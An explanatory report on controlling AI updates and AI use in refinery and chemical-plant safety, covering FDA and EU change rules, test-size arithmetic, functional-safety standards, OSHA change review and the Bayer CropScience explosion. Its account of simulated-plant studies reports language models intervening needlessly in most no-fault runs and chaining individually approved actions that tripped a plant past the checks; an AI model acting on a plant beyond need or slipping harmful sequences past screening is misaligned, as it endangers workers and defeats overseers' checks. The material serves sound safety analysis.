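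If an update misses a pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record the failure and hold the update back. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, and a change to the plan itself generally does too. A company that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court injunction. The FDA also recommends stating on the label that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance.

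Manufacturers have used these plans. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test data, and checked that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes the plan for Clarius OB AI, which measures fetuses in ultrasound images. The plan lists four modifications, each with a rationale, tests and an impact assessment. However, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024 documented a plan, perhaps partly because the FDA finished its guidance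 that December.

For the refinery's assistant, a plan on the same lines might look like this:

| Update | What the plant does first | When it goes to full review |
|---|---|---|
| Revised operating procedure in the assistant's library | Checks that the assistant quotes the new limits, and reruns the cases that use them | The assistant still gives an old limit after a second attempt |
| Repair to the surrounding software, same model | Runs a short set of cases and checks the display | The advice changes in any safety-related case |
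| Newer model from the same developer | Runs the full regression test against the original and current versions | The new model misses a pass mark |
| New permission, new supplier or fewer operators | Nothing, since the plan does not cover it | Always |

The third row stretches the precedent. Fibresolve has a narrow task with a known right answer, and its developers controlled the retraining. A new general-purpose model may differ from the old one in ways that its developer has not described and the plant's supplier does not know about, so replacing the model is hard to call a specific modification. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly says that the FDA's plans do not allow manufacturers "unrestricted model replacement". The precedent therefore fits small updates well but fits model replacement rather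 badly, and replacement is the update plants have most reason to worry about. A cautious plant would leave the third row out of its plan and send every new model to full review, at least for the first few.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must first check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. As CERRE explains, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial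 modifications.

The rule also applies to customers. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Before its engineers connect new tools to such a system, a plant would therefore want to know whether the change would make it responsible for the whole product.

It is unclear how much a provider can exempt by planning ahead. In one variant of CERRE's recruiting example, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. The European Commission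 was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. A plant that writes its own change plan can avoid this problem by refusing vague entries such as "model improvements".

Another example in the paper shows that advance approval can fail even when everybody follows the plan. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery, and two of the others use the rating to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, which falls within the approved plan and makes the ratings more accurate for the elderly. But the other vendors validated their systems on the old ratings, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. The same could happen at a refinery if the assistant used the output of a model that predicts pump failures. The register should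 therefore list what depends on each AI component, and the tests should cover those dependents.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including some critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

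Many plant tools will probably fall outside the high-risk class even then. For infrastructure, Annex III covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and does not mention refineries or chemical plants. The amending regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and the preamble excludes systems that solely assist users or optimise performance. A supplier that markets its product as help for operators could use that exclusion. The definition still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. That might cover a control-room assistant, but only where one of the two annexes applies.

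The European Union moved most requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a motive to describe later updates as minor. European plants can use the Act's concepts in their own procedures, but they cannot rely on the Act to control updates for at least the next year.

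### How many test cases are enough

Pass marks and regression tests help only if the test has enough cases to reveal a problem, and that takes more cases than most people would guess.

In the simplest result, the assistant handles every case correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the plant rules out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n* for small failure rates. If the assistant has no failures in 300 cases, the plant can therefore say that it fails less than 1% of the time. With no failures in 30 cases, the plant can say only that the rate is less than 10%, and getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. One failure in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

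An update raises a different question, which is whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of cases and the new one in 4%. The plant wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing one when the versions are equally good. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

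where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.04, this gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140. With only 300 cases per version, the chance of detecting the doubling falls to about 30%. A plant could therefore run what looks like a thorough test and miss a twofold deterioration seven times in ten.

The formula assumes that the two versions' failures are unrelated. A regression test runs both versions on the same cases, which can reduce the number needed. At best, if the new version fails every case that the old one failed and some others, about 400 cases would be enough. The plant cannot know beforehand how much the failures will overlap, so 1,140 is the safer number to plan for.

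Small deteriorations are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.5% would take nearly 14,000 cases per version, and four such rises would double the rate even though a test of practical size would miss each one. This is a good reason to follow the FDA's advice and compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one.

A failure rate also counts all mistakes equally. A plant would be wise to add cases that the assistant must never fail, so that a single recommendation to bypass an interlock blocks the release regardless of the overall score.

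### Can a plant write that many upsets?

A fair objection to this view is that no plant has 1,140 realistic upsets to test with. A unit with four serious upsets a year would need 75 years to collect 300 and 285 years to collect 1,140, and many of the older records would describe equipment that no longer exists. CISA and ASD's ACSC acknowledge that "safety-related edge cases" are difficult to capture in industrial data. Some engineers and operators could write realistic cases by hand, but they are the people the plant can least spare from other work.

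The reply is that plants can simulate upsets. The agencies recommend validating models in simulated environments before deployment, starting with simple tests and moving to more realistic ones with actual control hardware. Evonik's million operating scenarios show that a chemical company can produce simulated cases in bulk, although those were for optimising production, not handling emergencies. Many refineries already have simulators to train board operators. If engineers programmed 12 faults and ran each at five feed rates, four speeds of onset and five starting temperatures, they would have 1,200 cases.

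This answers the objection about quantity better than the one about realism. The 1,200 cases contain only 12 faults, and an assistant that misinterprets a stuck transmitter will probably do so at every feed rate. The cases are therefore far from independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. Running each case several times shows how consistent the answers are, which matters with language models, but it adds no new faults. The simulator also contains only what engineers thought to put in it. At Flixborough nobody had considered the turning force on the temporary pipe, and a simulator built by the same people would presumably have left it out.

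Marking the 1,140 answers at five minutes each would also take one engineer 95 hours, or more than two working weeks. The plant can automate part of this by entering the recommended steps into the simulator and checking whether the column stays within its limits, but advice such as "Check the level and consider reducing feed" is too vague to enter.

Plants could spread the cost by sharing test cases, since a stuck level transmitter on a distillation column is much the same problem in Texas and Antwerp. The supplier or an industry body could maintain a common set, and each plant could add cases for its own equipment and procedures. However, shared cases are more likely to end up in the training data of later models, which would then pass without being any better at handling upsets, so each plant would need to keep some cases private. A plant could also reduce the cost by pinning its version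 and updating once a year, so that it pays for one round of testing instead of twelve.

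## Third view: AI should be kept out of safety functions, whatever the review finds

People who hold the third view doubt that any review could show that an AI model is fit to protect a plant. A review certifies the system only as it was on the day it was reviewed. Adding more review triggers and regression tests makes the checks more frequent, but each check only samples the model's behaviour, because nobody can fully specify what the model will do. Sampling may be good enough for a tool that searches maintenance records, but on this view it is never good enough for the system that shuts down a furnace.

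CISA and ASD's ACSC come close to this position. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can produce plausible but false information, so language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person can step in. The agencies do not define a "safety decision". Closing a valve when the pressure passes its limit clearly is one, but it is less clear whether telling an operator that an alarm is false counts.

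### Why engineers separate control from protection

Engineers kept protection separate from control long before AI. Functional safety is the discipline of reducing risk with automatic systems. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and IEC 61511 covers the process industries. A safety function is an action that brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard threatens. One example is cutting the feed when a column is about to overfill. The ordinary control system holds the liquid level near its target, and a separate safety instrumented system cuts the feed if control fails.

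The control and safety systems have to be independent because a control failure is often the event the safety function has to handle. If both systems read one level transmitter and it sticks, the controller overfills the column and the safety system detects nothing wrong. Separate software is not enough. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant in which an interlock can command a vent valve to open fully while a fault in the valve stops it from opening, so the pressure still rises even though the interlock's logic is right.

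The standards also require evidence of reliability, which they grade in safety integrity levels. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts level 2, at which a railway function must fail less than once in a million hours, with the typical target for AI models of 80–99% accuracy. According to the paper, the need for higher integrity levels is why railways do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the line.

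The comparison is loose because accuracy measures errors per decision, while the railway limit is set in failures per hour. Process plants usually rate a rarely needed trip by its chance of failing when called on, and level 2 then means a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A model that was right 99% of the time would be at the edge of that range. Proving that a model meets the level is harder. By the arithmetic for regression tests, a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, all of which would have to resemble upsets that may not have happened yet. Engineers can check a conventional trip by reading its logic as well as by testing it.

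### What the standards allow for AI

Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to TR 5469, a technical report from ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind many of these standards. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The report offers an example of a scheme for deciding where AI could go. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can check it. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For class III, nobody knows of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models are likely to belong to class II or III, and a large language model would be hard to place in anything but class III. The scheme then considers how the plant uses the AI:

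| Usage level | Role of the AI | Outlook for class III technology |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Works inside the safety system, either making its decisions (A1) or in a lesser role such as diagnostics (A2) | No known method |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers to develop the safety system | No known method |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No known method |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Existing methods are enough |

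Level D is also the only level at which the scheme lets a model go on learning in service.

For language models, then, the third view matches the published guidance. The guidance may even go further, because of level C. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs a safety system (the demand rate). A control-room assistant will lower that rate if it helps operators catch upsets early and raise it if it misleads them. Either way, it seems to belong to level C, where the scheme offers no method for class III.

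Level D is harder to reach than it sounds. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an adviser designed for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. If gas leaks into a closed compartment, AI models estimate the size of the leak and forecast where the gas will build up, so that an operator can act early. A separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic and closes the valves when the hydrogen reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air, regardless of what the AI predicts. The paper therefore classifies the AI as level D. But the adviser is meant to help operators avoid the shutdown, which changes how often the plant needs it, and that is the technical report's own example of level C. The AI and the shutdown also use the same sensor readings.

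ISO and IEC do not appear to be heading for a ban on AI in safety functions. They wrote TR 5469 to help developers use AI appropriately in those functions, and they are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as a guide for people who integrate AI into safety functions. The entry for Part 3 from DIN, the German standards body, is titled *Artificial intelligence* and lists examples of AI used in safety functions and of conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The series is not finished. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing, also titled *Artificial intelligence*.

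### Language models in simulated plants

If nobody can specify a model fully, perhaps engineers can surround it with checks they can specify. Three studies have tried this in simulated plants. In each, language models supervised the ordinary controls and software screened their proposals. None of the studies put a language model inside the safety system.

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of four tanks with a clogged pipe. The right response was to increase the pump's power. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini proposed valve and pump settings, which the researchers tested on a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the plant. They described the plant to each model in three formats and expected 15 correct actions each time.

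Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested four model configurations as supervisors of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant that is unstable without control. The configurations were Claude Sonnet 5 at high and at low reasoning effort, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each ran 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time, for a total of 156 runs of 48 simulated hours each. The models could change setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. Each proposed action had to stay within fixed limits, and most also had to pass a simulation of the next six hours.

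Vyas and Mercangöz made 500 runs on a simulated reactor and distillation column, using 20 fault scenarios, four small models and five ways of checking proposals. They tested GPT-5 nano twice, once with repeated decisions for as long as a fault lasted and once, like the other models, with decisions only at new events. Eleven interlocks that the models could not alter protected the plant. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. With agents, it stopped this often:

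| Check on the model's proposals | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, beyond being a valid command | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules plus simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

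The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The models clearly helped, and the fixed rules seem to have helped the weakest model a lot. Using a language model to check a language model made the results worse in two of the five columns.

Most of these stops were interlocks working as designed, so the table mainly shows how often the plant needed them. The baseline also makes the AI look better, because "no agent" means nobody responded to the fault. In several scenarios, somebody only has to start a spare pump, which a board operator would presumably do.

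Alhazmi used stronger comparisons. With part of its conventional control switched off, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. Two of the four model configurations had no trips, one had one, and one had two. But the full conventional control system and a script of nine alarm rules had no trips either, and the plant made more product under full conventional control than under any of the models. The models were much better than the script at diagnosis. Sonnet 5 at high effort finished with the right cause in 26 of 39 runs, against 3 for the script. This suggests that a language model may be more useful for explaining an upset to an operator than for controlling the plant.

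### What the checks caught and missed

The checks were best at enforcing written rules. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz fed 20 deliberately bad proposals to their rule-based checks, which blocked 12 but not the other eight. Of the 12 blocked, four would have bypassed a protection, six called for emergency cooling or venting without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure.

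Simulation could also catch an action that was allowed but harmful. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the top of the column was leaking. Without a check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the digital twin screening its proposals, the system cut the feed and kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

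The clearest misses came from sequences of actions. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the composition of the feed fluctuated, but the ordinary controls could handle this unaided. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and made five changes between hours 4 and 9.6. Each passed the checks, but together they drained the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, and the plant tripped at hour 16.5, almost seven hours after the last change. The simulation tested each action separately and ran only six hours ahead.

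Every action the plant carried out before the three trips had passed the checks. The paper is inconsistent about whether the checks also rejected other proposals in one of those runs. The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where they should have done nothing, although only one of those interventions ended in a trip. When Alhazmi removed the checks, Sonnet 5 at high effort still completed all 39 runs, so its success did not depend on them.

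These results came from unusually favourable conditions that no real plant has. Alhazmi's simulation started from the exact state of the plant, with the active disturbance already identified, and Vyas and Mercangöz's digital twin was a perfect copy. In Alhazmi's design, the model could also query the simulator that was later used to check its proposals, so an error in the simulator could lead to a bad proposal and then allow it to pass the check.

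The models may also be too slow. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the models worked. If the pump that returns liquid to the column fails and nobody acts, the plant stops in about seven minutes. With a simulation-based check, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B took an average of between five and a half and seven minutes per decision, so on a running plant the spare pump might have started too late. Faster computers would help but would not extend what the check can predict.

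Together, the studies support keeping the independent interlocks, since the checks around a model did not provide the same protection. They are weaker evidence for keeping AI out of supervision, because the models often prevented a plant shutdown and none of the studies compared them with human operators.

### When to stop using the AI

A plant that gives AI any influence over its process has to decide in advance when to stop using it and what takes over. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, when a model failed the rule-based checks four times, none of its proposals reached the plant and the ordinary controls carried on. Gill and colleagues, who also used simulations, describe a safety system as their fallback, but when the retries run out, their published algorithm sends the latest proposal to the plant even though it has failed validation. That matters because their models missed 11 of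 the 90 expected actions. All 11 were pump actions, and raising the pump's power was the remedy for the clog.

CISA and ASD's ACSC leave plants to choose their own performance thresholds. A monthly accuracy score would be a poor choice for an assistant that advises on upsets, because on a unit with four serious upsets a year, about seven months in ten will contain none. Alhazmi proposes a faster test that compares measured levels and pressures with the predicted effects of earlier actions, and hands over to fixed logic or an operator when they diverge. The refinery could apply the same idea to its control-room assistant by hiding the advice whenever two level instruments disagree, which would deal with the stuck transmitter in the earlier example.

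Strict thresholds make the AI less useful. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, the share of operating time that the system ran without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to about 41% after Alhazmi added a conservative rule against unnecessary intervention.

Handing control to a person can also add risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious self-driving car because he has not noticed the black ice. A board operator might likewise override an assistant that was right, or take over during an upset when out of practice. The safest fallback is therefore one that needs no quick judgement, such as a trip or a fixed procedure for reducing the feed.

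### When the operator is part of the protection

AI that is kept out of the safety instrumented system can still affect safety if a person provides some of the protection. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that an operator's action can enter a plant's risk calculations as the start of an incident, as an independent protection layer, or as part of a safety instrumented function. IEC 61511 requires designers to take the operator's role into account. An AI assistant that advises the operator could affect all three kinds of action without any connection to the safety system.

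The main weakness of this view in its simplest form is that managers could ban AI from a plant's trips, let an assistant comment on every alarm, and believe they had followed the rule. In the refinery example, overfilling became ten times as frequent when the operator always believed the assistant's wrong advice, even though the trip had not changed.

Supporters can reply that the plant should withdraw, or at least recalculate, the credit for the operator's response, meaning the risk reduction that the hazard analysis assumes from it. On the figures assumed earlier, with an operator who mishandles one alarm in ten, the refinery's column overfills once in 10,000 years. Suppose this is also the most the company will tolerate.

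To withdraw the credit, the engineers assume that the operator always fails. The calculated overfill frequency is then once in 1,000 years, and the plant has to reduce it tenfold by other means. It could add a second independent trip that fails no more than one time in ten. The trip costs money, but the calculation no longer relies on how the operator responds to this alarm, so an unannounced model update cannot invalidate that part of it.

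To recalculate the credit, the engineers need to know how often the assistant would tell the operator to ignore a real alarm. Call this probability *w*. Assume that operators follow such advice 80% of the time and otherwise fail one time in ten, as before. When the advice is right, assume that it helps them and they fail only one time in twenty. The operator's chance of failure is then

*P* = *w* × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) + (1 − *w*) × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.77*w*

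| Treatment of the operator's response | Operator's chance of failure | Column overfills once in |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10 | 10,000 years |
| Assistant wrong in 5% of these alarms | 0.089 | about 11,300 years |
| Assistant wrong in 20% of these alarms | 0.204 | about 4,900 years |
| Credit withdrawn | 1 | 1,000 years |

The break-even point is about 6.5%. Below that, the assistant makes the column safer, so a complete ban on advice could make it somewhat less safe.

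*w* is hard to find because it is the assistant's error rate when the level control has already failed, not its overall error rate. The same fault may mislead the assistant as well, so an assistant that is wrong about 2% of all alarms could be wrong about half of the alarms that follow such a failure. To show with 95% confidence that *w* is below 6.5%, the plant would need about 45 varied cases of this one failure without a mistake, and would have to repeat the test after each update. It would also need a realistic figure for how often operators follow bad advice, which may change as they get used to the tool. Until the plant has that evidence, withdrawing the credit is the safer choice.

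Even then, the engineers have to count the upsets the assistant causes. If bad advice started one extra overfill every 20 years, the starting frequency would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 a year, and the final figure would rise by half whether or not the operator got any credit. This is worth checking because the models in Alhazmi's tests intervened needlessly, although they acted on the plant themselves and an operator might have ignored the same advice.

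Withdrawing credit for every alarm response could be expensive on a unit whose hazard analysis relies on many of them. A cheaper option is to stop the assistant from commenting on those alarms and have operators follow the written procedure. The plant would lose the assistant's help with some of its most important alarms, and engineers would have to update the list of excluded alarms whenever the hazard analysis began to rely on another one.

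## Does adopting an AI assistant trigger a review?

All three views assume that someone at the plant notices a new AI tool and treats it as a change. Paragraph (l) of the US rule may or may not apply, depending on whether the tool changes any of the five items it lists (process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities). This is clear for software that moves valves and less certain for tools further from the process.

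### Five cases, from the valve to the phone

OSHA does not seem to have ruled on any of the cases below, so the verdicts are only a reading of the rule's text.

| Case | Does paragraph (l) cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model that adjusts setpoints | Plainly | The model changes the plant's controls, which are process equipment |
| An assistant on the control-room screen | Arguably | It may change equipment or procedures, depending on how the plant installs and uses it |
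| A chatbot that drafts operating procedures | It covers the new procedure but misses the chatbot | The procedure is on the list, and office software is not |
| An AI feature that arrives in a control-system upgrade | Arguably | The upgrade is a change unless the plant classes it as a replacement in kind |
| An engineer's private use of a public chatbot | No | Nothing in the plant has changed |

An AI model that adjusts setpoints is the clearest case for a review. OSHA's non-binding guidance counts "computer program revisions" as equipment changes, and the binding text supports this, because paragraph (j), on maintenance, lists controls as process equipment, including sensors, alarms and interlocks. A plant that lets a trained model control two valves, as ENEOS did in Japan, has probably changed its procedures as well, since operators stop making the adjustments by hand and need instructions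 for taking back control. The model's individual adjustments need no review if they stay within approved limits, but on this reading retraining the model does, because it is another program revision.

An assistant that only gives advice is harder to classify. The refinery's assistant in the earlier example reads live measurements and warns operators, so an inspector could call it a monitoring device or an alarm. The refinery could reply that it is a reference tool, like a manual. That reply would be fairly convincing for a tablet with no live data, but much less so for warnings on the board operator's own screen.

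The other way to bring the assistant under the rule is through procedures. If the refinery rewrites its instructions for handling upsets to tell operators when to consult the assistant, it has changed a procedure and has to review the change. But if it installs the assistant without changing its procedures, it can claim that nothing on the list has changed. This is perverse, because a plant may avoid a review by leaving operators to work out for themselves how to use the assistant.

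OSHA's 2009 memorandum on organisational change weakens that claim. Reorganisations and budget cuts are not on the list either, but Fairfax wrote that they need review if they lead to changes that can affect a covered process, or "could be reasonably expected to" do so. One example is a maintenance budget cut that forces a plant to inspect equipment less often, which changes an inspection procedure. By the same reasoning, if operators will predictably consult an assistant before answering an alarm, the plant has changed its alarm response even if the written procedure stays the same. This is probably the best argument for coverage, but it is only an analogy. The memorandum does not mention software, and Fairfax wrote that it adds no new types of change to the list.

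A plant that uses a chatbot to draft operating procedures must review each revised procedure, as it would if a person had drafted it, but it has no more duty to review the chatbot than to review a word processor. The danger is that the draft may contain changes that aren't listed on the management-of-change form. For example, an engineer might ask the chatbot to add a new temperature limit to a 40-page procedure and tidy the wording, then list only the new limit on the form. If the chatbot has also merged two steps, so that the operator now opens the steam valve before checking that liquid is circulating, reviewers who look only at the limit will approve the new order without seeing it.

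Comparing the draft with the last approved version would reveal the merged step with almost no effort. But if the chatbot has reworded every sentence, the comparison will mark the whole document as changed, and somebody will have to read all 40 pages. A plant can avoid this by letting the chatbot edit only the passages affected by the change.

Cheap drafting could also produce more revisions than reviewers can handle, a problem Schweidtmann (2026) warns of in *ChemE-as-Code*. The paper describes an open-source platform on which AI agents draft a plant's engineering files, including its drawings and hazard study. The agents produced a preliminary design package for an ammonia plant for $224 in model charges, though no independent engineer has reviewed the design. To help manage the volume of revisions, the platform runs automated checks on each one. Under the proposed workflow, a draft remains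 a proposal until a responsible engineer accepts it. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the files, the checks found only those that their rules covered. Automated checks could therefore reduce the work of reviewers but not replace them.

Read literally, the exemption for replacements in kind could let a plant install an AI feature without a review if the feature is part of a control-system upgrade. Installing the upgrade is a program revision, which the rule would otherwise cover. But a new version that keeps all the old functions and adds an AI feature still satisfies a specification that listed only the old functions, so it could count as a replacement in kind.

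The insurer AXA XL recommends a stricter test in its guideline on change review. A replacement in kind must meet the original specification "and so does not change the hazards in kind or degree", and whoever decides has to know about related factors that the specification leaves out. A feature that ranks alarms or suggests actions would fail this test, because it can mislead an operator in ways the old version could not. AXA XL says plants exempt routine replacements because a review system that had to handle every one would soon break down. For software, a reasonable compromise is to have an engineer read the release notes for each upgrade and to keep any new AI feature off until the plant has reviewed it. This works only if new features appear in the notes and the plant can turn them off.

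### Unofficial use of chatbots

An engineer who uses a personal phone to ask a public chatbot about a relief valve has not changed anything in the plant. Nobody has decided to adopt a tool, so nobody fills in a form. The management-of-change rule applies only if the answer later leads to a change.

Sometimes a chatbot's output goes to review as part of another change, as when an engineer copies its calculation into the technical basis for a larger pump. The reviewers may not know where the calculation came from, and they may check it less carefully because it reads like the work of a competent colleague. A more worrying case is a board operator who asks the chatbot at night why a pressure is rising and acts on the answer. The operator has proposed no change and may leave no record, so reviewers have nothing to examine.

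Nobody seems to have measured how often AI tools are used unofficially in control rooms. HSE's survey found that language models are already widely used to write risk assessments, which makes some unofficial use likely, but writing a risk assessment in an office differs from handling a process upset.

A ban on public chatbots is hard to enforce on personal phones and may mostly teach people to hide what they do. A plant would probably do better to provide an approved tool that keeps a log, and to add a question to the change form about whether AI produced any of the technical basis and who checked it. The policy itself may also need a review. Fairfax lists policy changes as possible triggers if they affect a covered process, so a policy letting operators consult a chatbot during upsets would arguably need one. A plant with no policy avoids that question, which is the same perverse result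 as with the control-room assistant.

### How plants handle software changes now

Plants already review many changes to their software, and they are strictest with safety instrumented systems. Suppose engineers want a column's automatic trip to cut the feed when the level reaches 90% instead of 85%. Under IEC 61511, they first analyse the effect on safety, such as whether the valve would still close before the column overfilled. If the change could affect safety, they return to the earliest design stage it touches, here the written requirements for the trip, and redo the work from there. They need authorisation before they alter the program, and afterwards they test the trip and record what they changed.

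Sites differ more in how they handle changes to ordinary control logic. Typically an engineer fills in a change form, tests the new logic on an offline copy of the system, saves the old version and loads the new one. Retuning a controller changes how strongly it reacts, and many sites let engineers do this without a form.

Alarm settings have their own standard, ISA-18.2, which includes change review as a stage of managing an alarm. Plants that follow it keep a master alarm database, which lists the approved alarms and their settings, usually with the reason for each alarm and the operator's expected response. Software can compare the settings in use with the approved ones and list the differences. A related standard, ISA-101, also puts operators' displays under change review, although a busy site may well treat a redrawn screen as minor.

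These methods would work for an AI assistant's system prompt, warning thresholds and document library. These are ordinary text and settings, so engineers could keep an approved copy and check for differences, as they do with alarms. The methods would be much less useful for the model itself. When engineers compare two versions of a control program, they can see which lines have changed, but the same comparison for a language model would show billions of changed numbers and reveal almost nothing about how the answers will differ.

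### The Bayer CropScience explosion

On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The plant was restarting the unit that made methomyl, an insecticide, after an outage in which Bayer replaced both the vessel and the unit's control system. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

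The vessel, called the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl in hot solvent. The reaction gives off heat, so under the procedure operators were supposed to fill the vessel partly with clean solvent and heat it to about 135°C before adding any waste. The methomyl would then break down as it arrived instead of accumulating. This time operators fed the waste into a nearly empty, unheated vessel. By the time the reaction ran away, the contents were at least 40% methomyl, and the relief system could handle only about 1%.

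The control upgrade from a Honeywell system to a Siemens one changed the operators' work a good deal. The old display resembled a spreadsheet, and operators could change several variables at once from the keyboard. The new one showed pictures of the equipment, and operators changed one variable at a time with a mouse. Running some equipment took at least three of the five process screens. The operators had asked for overview screens, but these were not ready for the restart. Some units had also changed, so a tank level that used to appear as a percentage now appeared as a total quantity. Operators attached paper conversion sheets to the console, but some had not yet been made on the night of the explosion. One operator told investigators that "we were pretty much guessing" about the solvent settings.

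The solvent settings mattered because methomyl needs the right mix of solvents to form crystals, which the plant can then remove. During the restart the mix was wrong, so the methomyl stayed dissolved and ended up in the waste. The new control system was one reason, but workers had also left a valve out of a solvent line, and another valve was broken.

Bayer put the vessel replacement through change review, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the new vessel did not contribute to the explosion. With the control system, the board's main criticisms concern the preparations for start-up:

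- The pre-startup safety reviews did not directly involve operators or other specialists. Reviewers recorded that adequate procedures existed, although operators were using an unapproved draft that did not cover the new control system.
- They marked equipment checks as complete despite the missing valve and the broken one.
- They noticed that nobody had arranged enough technical support for the restart and named two people to deal with it, but set no deadline. An earlier change review, of a 2007 reorganisation, had also failed to deal adequately with support during unusual operations.
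- Managers had provided formal training when a neighbouring unit got the same control system in 2007. They assumed that those skills would carry over, and left methomyl operators to decide how much to practise.

A review of a whole project can miss smaller changes within it. During the upgrade, someone changed how the control system switched the residue treater from heating to cooling and did not document the change. About 15 minutes before the explosion, the system closed the heating and cooling valves at the same time and stopped the circulation. Bayer and the board agreed that this did not cause the explosion, because the cooler could not have removed enough heat anyway. But this part of the case most resembles an unannounced AI update, because staff discovered only during operation that the software behaved differently.

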